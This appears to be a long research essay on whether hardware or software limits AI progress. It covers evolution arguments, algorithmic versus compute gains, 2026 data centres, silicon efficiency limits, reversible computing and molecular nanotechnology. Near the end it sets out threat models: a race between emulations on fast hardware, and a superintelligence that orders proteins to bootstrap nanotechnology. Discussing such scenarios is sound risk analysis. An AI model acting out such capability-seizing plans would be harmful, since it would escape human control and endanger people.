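Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group, such as all intelligent beings. Every member of that group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so finding yourself on one is no evidence about how hard it was. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more people in your position, so under this assumption your existence is overwhelming evidence that it does. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepts this assumption should still believe intelligence evolves easily even if the biological evidence were a trillion trillion to one against it. They acknowledge that many people will object to settling a biological question with so little attention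 to the biological evidence.

Anyone who rejects the second assumption needs evidence that the selection effect can't distort. Octopuses provide some, because our existence guarantees only that our own ancestors became intelligent. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants, which separated from our line about 300 million and 100 million years ago, also use tools.

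This is good evidence that getting from a worm to a clever animal is not extraordinarily difficult. It doesn't cover the steps before the worm, including the nervous system, which evolved only once. It also doesn't cover the last step, from clever animal to human-level intelligence, which no other lineage has taken. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many ways in which intelligence might be hard to evolve, but not all of them.

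### Is software the real bottleneck?

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a simpler version of the hardware argument that doesn't mention evolution. In this version, cheap processing power will exceed the brain's within a few decades, and somebody will then probably write the software for human-level AI within another two decades. The second step is the weak point, because people can have a fast computer without knowing what to run on it.

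Sandberg reviewed the evidence in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about the work. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, yet AI had not improved nearly as much. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing, computer vision and the use of larger datasets, but better software often seemed to bring larger improvements.

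His explanation is that AI depends on rare ideas that have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't do what a thousand could do in ten, because each experiment takes time and the next one depends on its result. On this view, the arrival of molecular computers would leave AI about as far off as before, but a great deal of unused computing would be available when someone found the right idea.

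Complexity theory gives another reason to doubt the value of more computing. For some problems, adding one item doubles the work, so a computer a billion times faster can handle only about 30 more items in the same time. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that this argument is weak evidence about whether AI will be powerful, because it ignores additional resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. The reply is reasonable, because a chess program, for example, only has to look further ahead than its opponent, not work through every possible game.

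### What the record since 2012 shows

Modern AI consists mostly of neural networks trained on large amounts of data, and its history since 2012 provides a much better test of this question than anyone had in 2010. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold per year, and datasets about 2.5-fold. Progress in algorithms is harder to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually estimate how much of the improvement came from extra computing and credit the rest to algorithms. That remainder can easily include gains from better data.

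Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Among models trained in the same way, they expected capability C to rise with training compute F as

C = k log F + b

where k measures how much extra computing helps and b measures how good the training method is. From three generations of Meta's Llama models, they estimated an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models of each period, b rose by 0.297 per year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

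That number is very uncertain because k is in the exponent. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which gives a factor of four, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives a factor of twenty. The full range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

Leading models gained about 0.55 points of capability per year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would have given about 0.3. These figures suggest that better methods account for just over half of the gain, though the uncertainty in k means their share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths.

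*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds a similar split in reviewing Cotra's forecast. She predicted the growth in computing well, but assumed that algorithms would improve only about 1.3-fold per year, based mainly on a study of one fairly easy image-recognition task. Epoch AI's later estimates are about 3-fold per year for algorithms and 3.6-fold for computing. Together, these rates make "effective compute" grow 10.7-fold per year, with computing accounting for slightly more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also estimates about tenfold growth per year, but both estimates rely heavily on Epoch AI's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

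Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis of 231 language models, which found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold per year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times per year across the literature.

### Inventions that need computing

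The 2024 analysis implied that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to find the inventions responsible. The researchers trained small networks, changed their components one at a time, and measured how much computing each change saved. Most changes saved less than half of the computing. All the changes together made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

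Unlike the others, two changes saved more computing as the training run got larger. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to Transformers, which can process many words at once. The other was a better rule for dividing extra computing between a larger network and more data. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the savings from all the inventions considered multiply to a factor of 3,360, and these two changes account for 88 per cent of that on a logarithmic scale. For a very small training run, the total factor might be only 20.

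The result relies on a long extrapolation, because the largest networks in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. It is also sensitive to how LSTMs would have performed at sizes that hardly anyone has tried, and better tuning might narrow the gap. But the direction of the result helps explain the history, and it complicates the dispute over hardware and software. If the best ideas show their benefit only in large runs, researchers with small computers may test a good idea, see little improvement and drop it. Some of the ideas that seemed to be missing in 2010 may already have existed, without enough computing for researchers to recognise their value.

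*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier even more to computing, with only a modest contribution from algorithms that all developers share, a 7.5-fold gain over its sample period. It also finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in how much computing they need for the same capability, so private know-how matters a good deal. The computing needed for modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold. That fits poorly with the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues found in small training runs, although the 8,000 includes private and model-specific techniques that they did not test.

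### How far was the brute-force view right?

Yudkowsky's expectation has held up well in one respect. Developers have built very capable systems by applying a general learning method to enormous amounts of data and computing, and they still can't explain in detail how the resulting networks do most things. If the commenter's doubt covered this kind of learning as well as blind search, these systems are strong evidence against it.

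But this did not require rerunning evolution. The largest recent training runs use around 5 × 10^26 operations, about 200 trillion times fewer than Cotra's figure for evolution. Much of the difference probably comes from the data. A language model learns from text written by people, whose minds evolution had already produced. Human engineers also designed the network and the training method, and by the estimates above, their improvements account for roughly half of the progress.

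Judging by energy alone, cheap computing could have replaced those improvements. Suppose a researcher in 2012 had owned a rod-logic computer but knew only about LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10^22 operations as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Matching such a model with an LSTM would take more than 3,360 times as much computing, because the disadvantage of an LSTM grows with scale. Even if it took a million times as much, the run would need 1.3 × 10^28 operations, and the electricity would cost $36,000 on Drexler's figures.

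Running an LSTM on the rod-logic machine would be a problem, because an LSTM has to read each passage in order, while the machine gets its speed from a trillion slow processors working at once. Getting enough text would be a bigger problem. Under the rule that Gundlach and colleagues treat as correct, the size of the network and the amount of data should increase in the same proportion, so each grows with the square root of the computing. A million times the computing therefore calls for a thousand times the text, and nanofactories would not increase the amount people write.

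Data may already deserve more credit than it usually gets. Gundlach and colleagues note that most older web datasets in one large comparison were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, but that one newer dataset is claimed to give a tenfold gain. They also cite a September 2026 podcast episode by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If datasets keep growing 2.5-fold per year, they will be about a hundred times larger in five years, but people won't have written a hundred times as much by then.

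Developers can partly get around this by having models generate their own experience. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This is the nearest thing to brute-force search in current AI, and it helped produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in the computing used for initial training would have, although reasoning models cost much more to run.

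Ho and colleagues found that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The timing suggests that reasoning models may have contributed, but their method also detected a speed-up in 38 per cent of simulated histories that had none.

Cheap molecular computing would most directly help reinforcement learning, where the number of attempts is limited mainly by their cost. Reinforcement learning works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer in moments. If checking an answer means growing cells or testing a new material, a faster computer can propose more candidates, but each test takes just as long.

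## Have ordinary chips made the argument obsolete?

Developers trained all of these AI systems on silicon chips, while molecular computers remained on paper. The hardware forecasts of the 1990s help to show whether anyone should have expected this. Bostrom made three in his 1998 paper:

- silicon as then known would reach its physical limit in about 2007;
- the best supercomputers would reach 10^14 operations per second, his lower estimate for the brain, between 2004 and 2008;
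- they would reach 10^17, his upper estimate, between 2015 and 2024.

The second and third forecasts were right. The fastest computer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and Bostrom's postscript of October 2005 records IBM's Blue Gene/L at 2.6 × 10^14, a doubling about every 12 or 13 months. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed 10^17 in June 2018, reaching 1.2 × 10^17 on the standard benchmark. The average doubling time since 2005 had by then lengthened to 17 months, still within the 18 he had allowed for.

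The 2007 forecast is harder to judge. Bostrom was talking about the silicon technology of his day, and he listed ways to get past its limit, such as making chips with extreme ultraviolet light and running many processors at once. The industry now does both. But clock speeds did stop rising in the mid-2000s, as Frank notes, which is close to Bostrom's date. Manufacturers started putting several processors on each chip instead. Progress also got more expensive. Bostrom put the price of a modern chip factory at over $2 billion, and by 2017 Frank put it at about $10 billion.

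Moravec's forecasts for cheap machines held up too. He expected a $10,000 machine to perform 10^13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. In August 2023, Nvidia's H100 AI chip sold for about $30,000 and performed about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Even allowing for the low precision and the cost of the rest of the computer, the H100 comfortably beats his forecast.

The forecasts for software were less accurate. Bostrom guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand how the brain learns well enough for programmers to imitate it. Neuroscientists didn't reach that understanding, and AI advanced by a different route.

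### The largest machines of 2026

AI companies now hold the record for computing at a single site. Epoch AI measures this record in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the H100's peak speed, and finds that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its projection for July 2026 put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, in first place with 1.1 million. A later comparison implies a similar figure of nearly 1.2 million. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, and *Our latest work* puts that at 7 per cent of Colossus 2.

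According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the unit compares chips at 8-bit precision. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. If the newer chips in Colossus 2 have the same ratio, the site can perform about 1.1 × 10^21 16-bit operations per second, which is 11,000 times Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain.

By coincidence, it is also about the speed of the sugar-cube computer, if one calculation counts as one instruction. The cube would use 100 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts, nearly ten thousand times as much. (Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site has a slightly larger power supply, at 1,037 megawatts, but less computing.)

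Dividing Colossus 2's speed by its power gives about 1.2 × 10^12 operations per joule. The power figure covers the servers and AI chips but not cooling. The result is a peak figure, and it is uncertain because Epoch AI expects only about 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An H100 by itself performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Colossus 2 could repeat it in just over five days if it ran at peak speed throughout, which real training runs don't achieve. The electricity would cost about $12 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10^26 operations, and extrapolates that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. But the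 largest run doesn't always produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals.

### What AI has achieved without nanotechnology

By late 2026, the best AI systems can do a good deal of expert work on a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 turned a small USB keyboard into a games console from a single prompt. He calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi relays Anthropic's claims that the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics and can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. OpenAI's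 *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a record score for GPT-6.2 Astra on a test of multistep professional work. AI systems have done less well in tests on real jobs. Epoch AI gave both models and four others tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an earlier model, Fable 5, completed 15.8 per cent of a set of freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept, up from 2.5 per cent for the best system when the test was first released. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence that models learn from experience when they play the same complex game repeatedly.

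Molecular nanotechnology was therefore not necessary for AI at this level. Whether it is necessary for superintelligence is less certain, because nobody has built a superintelligence. But silicon already exceeds most estimates of the computing a brain needs, and nobody has shown that a superintelligence would need more than silicon can supply. Anyone who argues that molecular computers are essential has to explain what the extra computing is for.

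### How much further can silicon go?

CMOS, the standard kind of chip circuitry, stores a bit as electric charge and turns most of the stored energy into heat whenever the bit changes. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how little energy such a chip could use per calculation. Their model has two parts:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

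The first part, for the transistors, assumes that a reliable switch uses between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, or about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, and that multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 30 to 3,000 switches. The second part, for charging the wires, allows the average wire to shrink from about 240 nanometres to between 12.5 and 190, and the voltage to fall from about 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.6. Leakage, the current that escapes through transistors when they are off, is too small to matter in most cases.

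They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and combined them. The result centres on 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the efficiency of an H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the remaining improvement could easily be from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

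The paper puts the best case for the wires at 1.3 × 10^18 operations per joule, but its inputs give 1.3 × 10^19. With the corrected figure, the wires and the transistors contribute about equally to the limit.

The energy efficiency of graphics chips has been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years from the paper's date, so silicon would reach its limit in the mid-2040s. Progress may well slow before then. Ho and colleagues cite an industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates falls only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037.

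The estimate also covers only ordinary digital chips. It leaves out reversible logic, optical links, carbon nanotube wires and designs that compute inside the memory, so hardware that uses these could exceed the limit without being built atom by atom.

### The remaining gap

The table compares the molecular designs with Colossus 2 and the estimated limit for silicon. It counts each rod-logic instruction as one 16-bit operation.

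| Hardware | Operations per joule | Compared with Colossus 2 | Compared with silicon's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, at peak | 1.2 × 10^12 | 1 | 0.004 |
| Silicon at its estimated limit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 250 | 1 |
| Rod logic with 100 to 1,000 times the friction | 8 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 | 70 to 600 | 0.3 to 2.4 |
| Rod logic as claimed | 10^16 | 8,600 | 34 |
| Links and joints, with clock losses | 3 × 10^18 | 3 million | 11,000 |
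| Links and joints as claimed | 10^21 | 900 million | 3 million |

If Drexler's figures are right, rod logic would be almost ten thousand times as efficient as today's best hardware, but only about 34 times as efficient as the best silicon. If the critic of his friction figure is right, rod logic might be no more efficient than the best silicon. The much larger factors in the last two rows depend on reversible computing and on a clock that nobody has designed.

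The molecular figures leave out main memory and the links between processors, which use a lot of power in real machines. By Ho and colleagues' figures for current chips, fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much energy as one calculation. Chips limit the energy spent on fetching by using each number many times after retrieving it. A molecular computer would have to do the same, and nobody knows how much energy its memory would need.

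However, Drexler's processor is a general-purpose machine that runs a million gates for every instruction, while AI chips devote much of their area to multiplication. Suppose the rods were arranged as multipliers, with 25,000 gates per calculation. With Drexler's friction figure and one 32-bit number erased per calculation, the machine would perform about 2 × 10^18 operations per joule. That is two million times as efficient as Colossus 2 and 8,000 times as efficient as silicon's limit, again without counting memory. With a thousand times the friction, it would still be about ten times as efficient as silicon's limit. The critic's objection therefore weakens the case for a specialised machine much less than the case for the benchmark processor.

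### Would anyone notice the difference?

Electricity is only a small part of the cost of computing today. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, while the chip itself costs $30,000. A chip that had the same price but used no power would save its owner less than a tenth of the combined cost. For now, cheaper manufacturing could therefore save more money than greater energy efficiency.

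Buyers have reason to want cheaper chips. According to Epoch AI, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Supply is also growing fast. In that quarter, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of one family of AI chips, more computing power than all of Colossus 2.

If chips become cheap, energy sets the minimum price of computing. The electricity for a training run like Grok 4's would cost $12 million at Colossus 2's efficiency, about $48,000 at silicon's estimated limit, and $1,400 with rod logic. The first reduction matters much more to a developer than the second, at least for a run of that size.

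If training compute keeps growing fivefold per year, a run a thousand times larger than Grok 4's would arrive a little over four years after it. That run would need 50 gigawatts to finish in 100 days at Colossus 2's efficiency. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have a combined 15.7 gigawatts for computing, or 20.4 with cooling and other overheads, which is more than New York City's peak demand. Silicon at the limit of its efficiency could do the same run on 200 megawatts.

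Silicon's eventual limit would therefore not prevent a run of that size. But chips become only about 30 per cent more efficient each year, while training compute has been growing by 400 per cent a year, and companies have made up the difference with more chips and more power stations. They can't do that indefinitely. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by 2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2.3 gigawatts, only about twice the size of the largest today. Molecular computers would therefore be extremely valuable if they arrived within the next few years, but if they arrived in the 2040s, they would be competing with much better silicon.

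Memory is another constraint. AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor to deliver data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available as Huawei in 2026, and considers this shortage Huawei's main constraint until about 2028. A molecular computer's speed would likewise be of little use without enough memory.

### Stacking chips

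One way to improve on flat chips is to build upwards. In a 1998 postscript, Bostrom welcomed a method from Irvine Sensors Corporation for stacking chips, which allows more connections between them. Memory makers now stack their chips routinely, but stacking logic is harder. Huawei plans to do this with a technology called LogicFolding, which would fit more transistors into a given area without shrinking them. The first AI chip to use it won't arrive until 2030, according to Epoch AI.

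Stacking shortens the wires, which use much of the energy in a modern chip. It doesn't reduce the energy the transistors use to switch, and it makes cooling harder. An H100 gives off 700 watts from a chip of about 8 square centimetres, or 86 watts per square centimetre. Ten such layers, all running at full speed, would give off about 860 watts per square centimetre through the same area. Cooling the stack would use up some of the energy saved by shorter wires, so stacking can provide part of a molecular computer's density but very little of its efficiency.

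### Reversible silicon

Reversible computing could save much more energy, and engineers can build the circuits from ordinary transistors. In an ordinary circuit, the voltage changes abruptly and the stored energy turns into heat. In "adiabatic" logic, the power supply raises and lowers the voltage gradually, so most of the charge can flow back and be reused. The circuit also has to undo its calculation, as in Bennett's method. *RENESIS*, a program that turns ordinary circuit designs into adiabatic ones, was developed partly to find out whether the energy saved is worth the extra circuitry.

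The British company Vaire Computing has gone furthest towards a commercial product. Its test chip, Ice River, has a built-in power supply that recycles energy, which Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* compares to a pendulum. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports "energy-recovery factors" of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers, at 500 megahertz. If a factor of 1 means no saving, the adder used 29 per cent less energy than it would have without recovery, which fits the figure of about 30 per cent in TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*.

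That saving is real but small, and the chip was made with an old 22-nanometre process. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately kept the logic on its first chip simple and had concentrated on the power supply. Vaire has claimed much larger savings than it has measured. In May 2025, Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune*, Vaire said its components could halve the electricity for many computations, but nobody had independently verified this. Fanatical Futurist (2025) reports that the company's road map includes a 4,000-fold improvement, probably 10 or 15 years away. This planned improvement is nearly 3,000 times the measured factor of 1.41. Applied to an H100, it would give about 5.6 × 10^15 operations per joule, more than half of what Drexler claimed for rod logic.

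*Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) simulated gates, a small multiplier and a 4-bit comparator on a more modern process. The adiabatic circuits used as little as about a fifth of the energy of ordinary ones, but only at reduced speeds. *RENESIS* (2026) reports that energy use falls roughly in proportion to speed, and recommends such circuits for highly repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy. Training a neural network is this kind of work.

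The price of chips is the main obstacle to reversible computing. Suppose a reversible chip cost as much as an H100 and used a fifth of the energy per operation, but ran at half the speed. To match the H100's speed, a customer would have to spend another $30,000 on a second chip, and would save $2,400 of electricity over five years. The trade is better for a company that makes its own chips, because it avoids the seller's markup, and Ho and colleagues say that the cost of electricity is becoming comparable to the cost of making a chip. But reversible computing saves the most energy for people who can afford a great many slow processors, and they could afford that many only if manufacturing were very cheap.

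### Superconductors and light

Circuits can also recycle energy with kinetic inductors, which are usually superconducting and store energy in the motion of electric charges. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) models a reversible circuit that recycles 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, even after counting losses in the resistors that damp unwanted oscillations. That would be a thirtyfold saving, far better than Vaire's measured result, but it comes from a model rather than a working computer.

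Refrigeration could easily cancel a saving of that size. If the whole circuit had to operate at 4 kelvin, the 74-fold energy overhead of cooling would outweigh the saving even with a perfect refrigerator. To save energy overall, the circuit would also have to work with much weaker signals than an ordinary chip, as Likharev's superconducting device was meant to.

Light is more promising for carrying data than for logic. Ho and colleagues list about 0.6 picojoules for sending a bit across a chip and 1 to 10 picojoules for sending it to another chip, compared with 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit calculation. Optical links could reduce the energy used to move data, especially over longer distances. Light is harder to use for logic because a gate needs one signal to control another, and beams of light normally pass through each other without effect. Optical parts are also large. The channels that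 guide light on a silicon chip are typically about half a micrometre wide, slightly wider than Drexler's entire processor.

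## Which will come first, and does the order matter?

In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he reported that Drexler's rough estimate had been 2015. Anyone who believed these dates had good reason to expect nanocomputers before human-level AI, and to wonder whether that order would be good.

### The argument for AI first

Yudkowsky addressed the question in a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He thought the answer depended on whether having one technology would help people deal with the other, and had little to do with which is more dangerous.

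A safe superintelligence should help considerably with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected people to need the help, because weapons are usually less sophisticated than the defences against them. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. He could see no way for nanotechnology to help make superintelligence safe. Huge nanocomputers would let people build an AI with less understanding of how it works, but wouldn't help them give it safe goals. He therefore considered any technology that increases the supply of computing a net harm.

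Bostrom made a similar argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A safe superintelligence that came first could help people with later dangers, including those of nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first, people would face its dangers unaided and then still face those of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and nanotechnology 10 per cent, but that a safe superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 1 per cent. The total risk is then 21 per cent with AI first and 28 per cent with nanotechnology first. If nanocomputers also raised the risk from AI to 30 per cent, the total with nanotechnology first would be 37 per cent.

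Bostrom gave several reasons why better hardware might raise the risk from AI. It would bring AI sooner, leaving less time to work out how to control it. It would lower the skill needed to build AI and encourage brute-force methods, which may produce systems that are harder to control. It would also make a sudden jump in ability more likely.

By the same numbers, developing nanotechnology first would be safer if it somehow reduced the risk from AI from 20 per cent to less than 12 per cent.

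### Could nanotechnology make AI safer?

The most plausible way is through human minds. Nanotechnology might make it possible to scan a brain and improve the copy, and some people would rather trust an enhanced human than a program with unfamiliar goals. One reader told Yudkowsky that if he really feared brute-force AI, he should want slower AI research and faster work on human intelligence, since smarter people would be more likely to make AI safe.

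Yudkowsky agreed that smarter people would help, but he thought enhancement was far behind AI and was unwilling to wait for it. Early work on AI safety would do no harm if enhancement came first, but waiting would leave people with nothing ready if AI did. He also doubted that enhanced humans would be safe, because enhancement could drive a superhuman mind insane, and that mind could also cause a catastrophe.

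Another possibility was that the two technologies would arrive together because each would speed up the other. A Foresight Institute essay from around 2009 raised this idea without settling it. Its writer had already automated some design work in the 1990s with a program that designed microprocessors from a description of their instructions. He guessed that real AI was about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade after that. Critics compare powerful technologies to loaded guns in the hands of children, and he suggested that AI, if built properly, could provide adult supervision.

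### An emulation race on fast hardware

A hardware overhang would make a small lead much more valuable. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an imagined race in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

In the scenario, nanofactories already exist and several countries are trying to emulate human brains. One team succeeds a day before the others, whose emulations still have seizures and memory faults. The successful emulations run 10,000 times faster than people, so they have 27 years of their own time to improve themselves before another team succeeds.

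In a second version, the competing emulations all work, but one team discovers how to make its emulations think 50 per cent faster and keeps the method secret for 50 minutes. In that time, the rival emulations live through about a year, while the team's own live through a year and a half. If the team's emulations use the extra half-year to find another such improvement, their lead grows.

Things would go very differently if researchers perfected emulation first, on computers too slow to run a brain at full speed.

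| Speed of the emulations | A lead of 50 minutes is worth | A lead of one day is worth |
|---|---|---|
| One-hundredth of human speed | 30 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 10,000 times human speed | about a year | 27 years |
| A million times human speed | 95 years | 2,700 years |

Hanson asked whether the first version depended on manufacturing. He wanted to know if Yudkowsky meant that nanofactories needing almost nothing from outside could double in much less than a day, so that the leading team could soon make more emulations than all its rivals together. Yudkowsky answered that it didn't depend on manufacturing. The team would already have nanocomputers, and he guessed that a cubic metre of them and a megawatt of electricity would be enough.

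By Drexler's figures, rod logic using a megawatt of power would perform 10^22 instructions per second. If simulating a brain takes 10^17 operations per second, Bostrom's upper estimate, that is enough to run ten researchers at 10,000 times human speed. If it takes the 10^19 needed to track every firing neuron, a megawatt would run only one researcher, at 1,000 times human speed. Running ten at 10,000 times human speed would then take 100 megawatts, which a government could supply.

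The scenario later has the emulations reach a million times human speed, which is too fast for rod logic. At that speed, an emulation that updates every connection each millisecond of simulated time would have to finish each update in a nanosecond. Drexler's processor completes only one cycle in that time, and the brain-emulation roadmap allows ten operations for each update, so the limit would be around 100,000 times human speed even if the data were always ready. An electronic molecular computer might be faster.

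Yudkowsky accepted that trade could keep the race stable. If each team got most of its improvements from others, one private discovery wouldn't compound much.

Another reader raised a more serious problem, asking how much research time is spent waiting for programs and experiments to finish. Physicists who think faster wouldn't make a particle accelerator collect data any faster. If a tenth of a project's time goes on things that can't be sped up, the project can go at most ten times faster, however fast its researchers think. A lead of 50 minutes is then worth about eight hours of ordinary progress instead of a year. The race is therefore most dangerous if emulations can improve themselves almost entirely inside a computer.

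### AI as the developer of nanotechnology

Capable AI already exists and nanofactories are still hypothetical, so superintelligence now looks much more likely to come first. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter also considered this order. In his scenario, a superintelligence learns to predict how proteins fold, orders proteins from a commercial laboratory, and uses the simple machines they form to build better ones. He guessed that the laboratory work would take about a week, which would be about 19,000 years for a mind running a million times faster than a human one. He stressed that he had only imagined the scenario.

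AI has since completed the first step without being superintelligent. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler recalls that he proposed protein design in 1981 as the way to build the first molecular machines. Progress was disappointing for 40 years, until DeepMind's AlphaFold and later programs that generate new proteins removed the obstacle. He still expects a long series of developments after proteins, including several more generations of materials and devices. He thinks design will be the bottleneck and AI will determine the pace. He also considers nanotechnology secondary to AI, since advances in robotics and automated research point in the same direction.

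Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes a much bolder forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably invent something like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. The essay objects that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult such technologies are. It recommends choosing one technology, assuming a number of AI workers and their speed and equipment, and estimating how long they would take to develop it. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could do it in a few years, smarter ones could too.

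One small part of that estimate is the time needed for the final test of tool designs that already work. A tool for making rod-logic interlocks should fail no more than about once in 2,000 placements. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 6,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At ten minutes each, that is 42 days of continuous work on one microscope, or just over a year for all nine of the tools that Freitas and Merkle proposed. A hundred microscopes would shorten the year to four days, but a faster mind with one microscope would still need the full year.

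### Could simulation replace the experiments?

Drexler says that molecular dynamics software can easily model the machinery. But the founder of a molecular nanotechnology company said in an online discussion that existing chemistry software was far too imprecise to plan reliable mechanosynthesis in diamond-like materials, even though a simulation could take days or weeks.

They may both be right, because they are talking about different calculations. Molecular dynamics usually treats atoms as balls joined by springs, which is accurate enough to show how a finished rod bends. Predicting whether a bond will break requires working out what the electrons do, which takes far more computation. The founder thought adequate methods would need computing proportional to the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the size would take 128 times as much.

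Even molecular computers would help little with accurate simulations of atoms. Drexler's rod logic would be about 8,600 times as efficient as the largest AI site of 2026, but with the same electricity it could simulate a system only 3.6 times as large. Some approximations need less computing. For example, chemists can train a neural network on accurate calculations for small groups of atoms and apply it to larger ones. AI could help most by improving this kind of software. Somebody would still have to check the results against experiments, since two simulations of the same germanium tool disagreed, with one finding that it usually fails and the other that it always works.

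A computational physicist who studies nanoscale systems argued in another online discussion that AI would speed up nanotechnology, but that progress would still be slow. People would still have to order parts, prepare samples and find out what had gone wrong in the last experiment. He guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research. An automated laboratory could avoid some of the delays, but building one would be a massive undertaking, and the AI couldn't use nanotechnology to do it.

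His main opponent replied that the current rate was the wrong guide. He argued that a million superintelligences could do many times more research than humans ever have, with people doing the physical work, and that they might build an automated laboratory in a year or two. Since nobody knows how much research the problem needs, he thought estimates should cover a wide range, and that superintelligences could do enough research to meet a good part of that range. He put the chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory at about 50 per cent, but admitted he had more or less made the number up.

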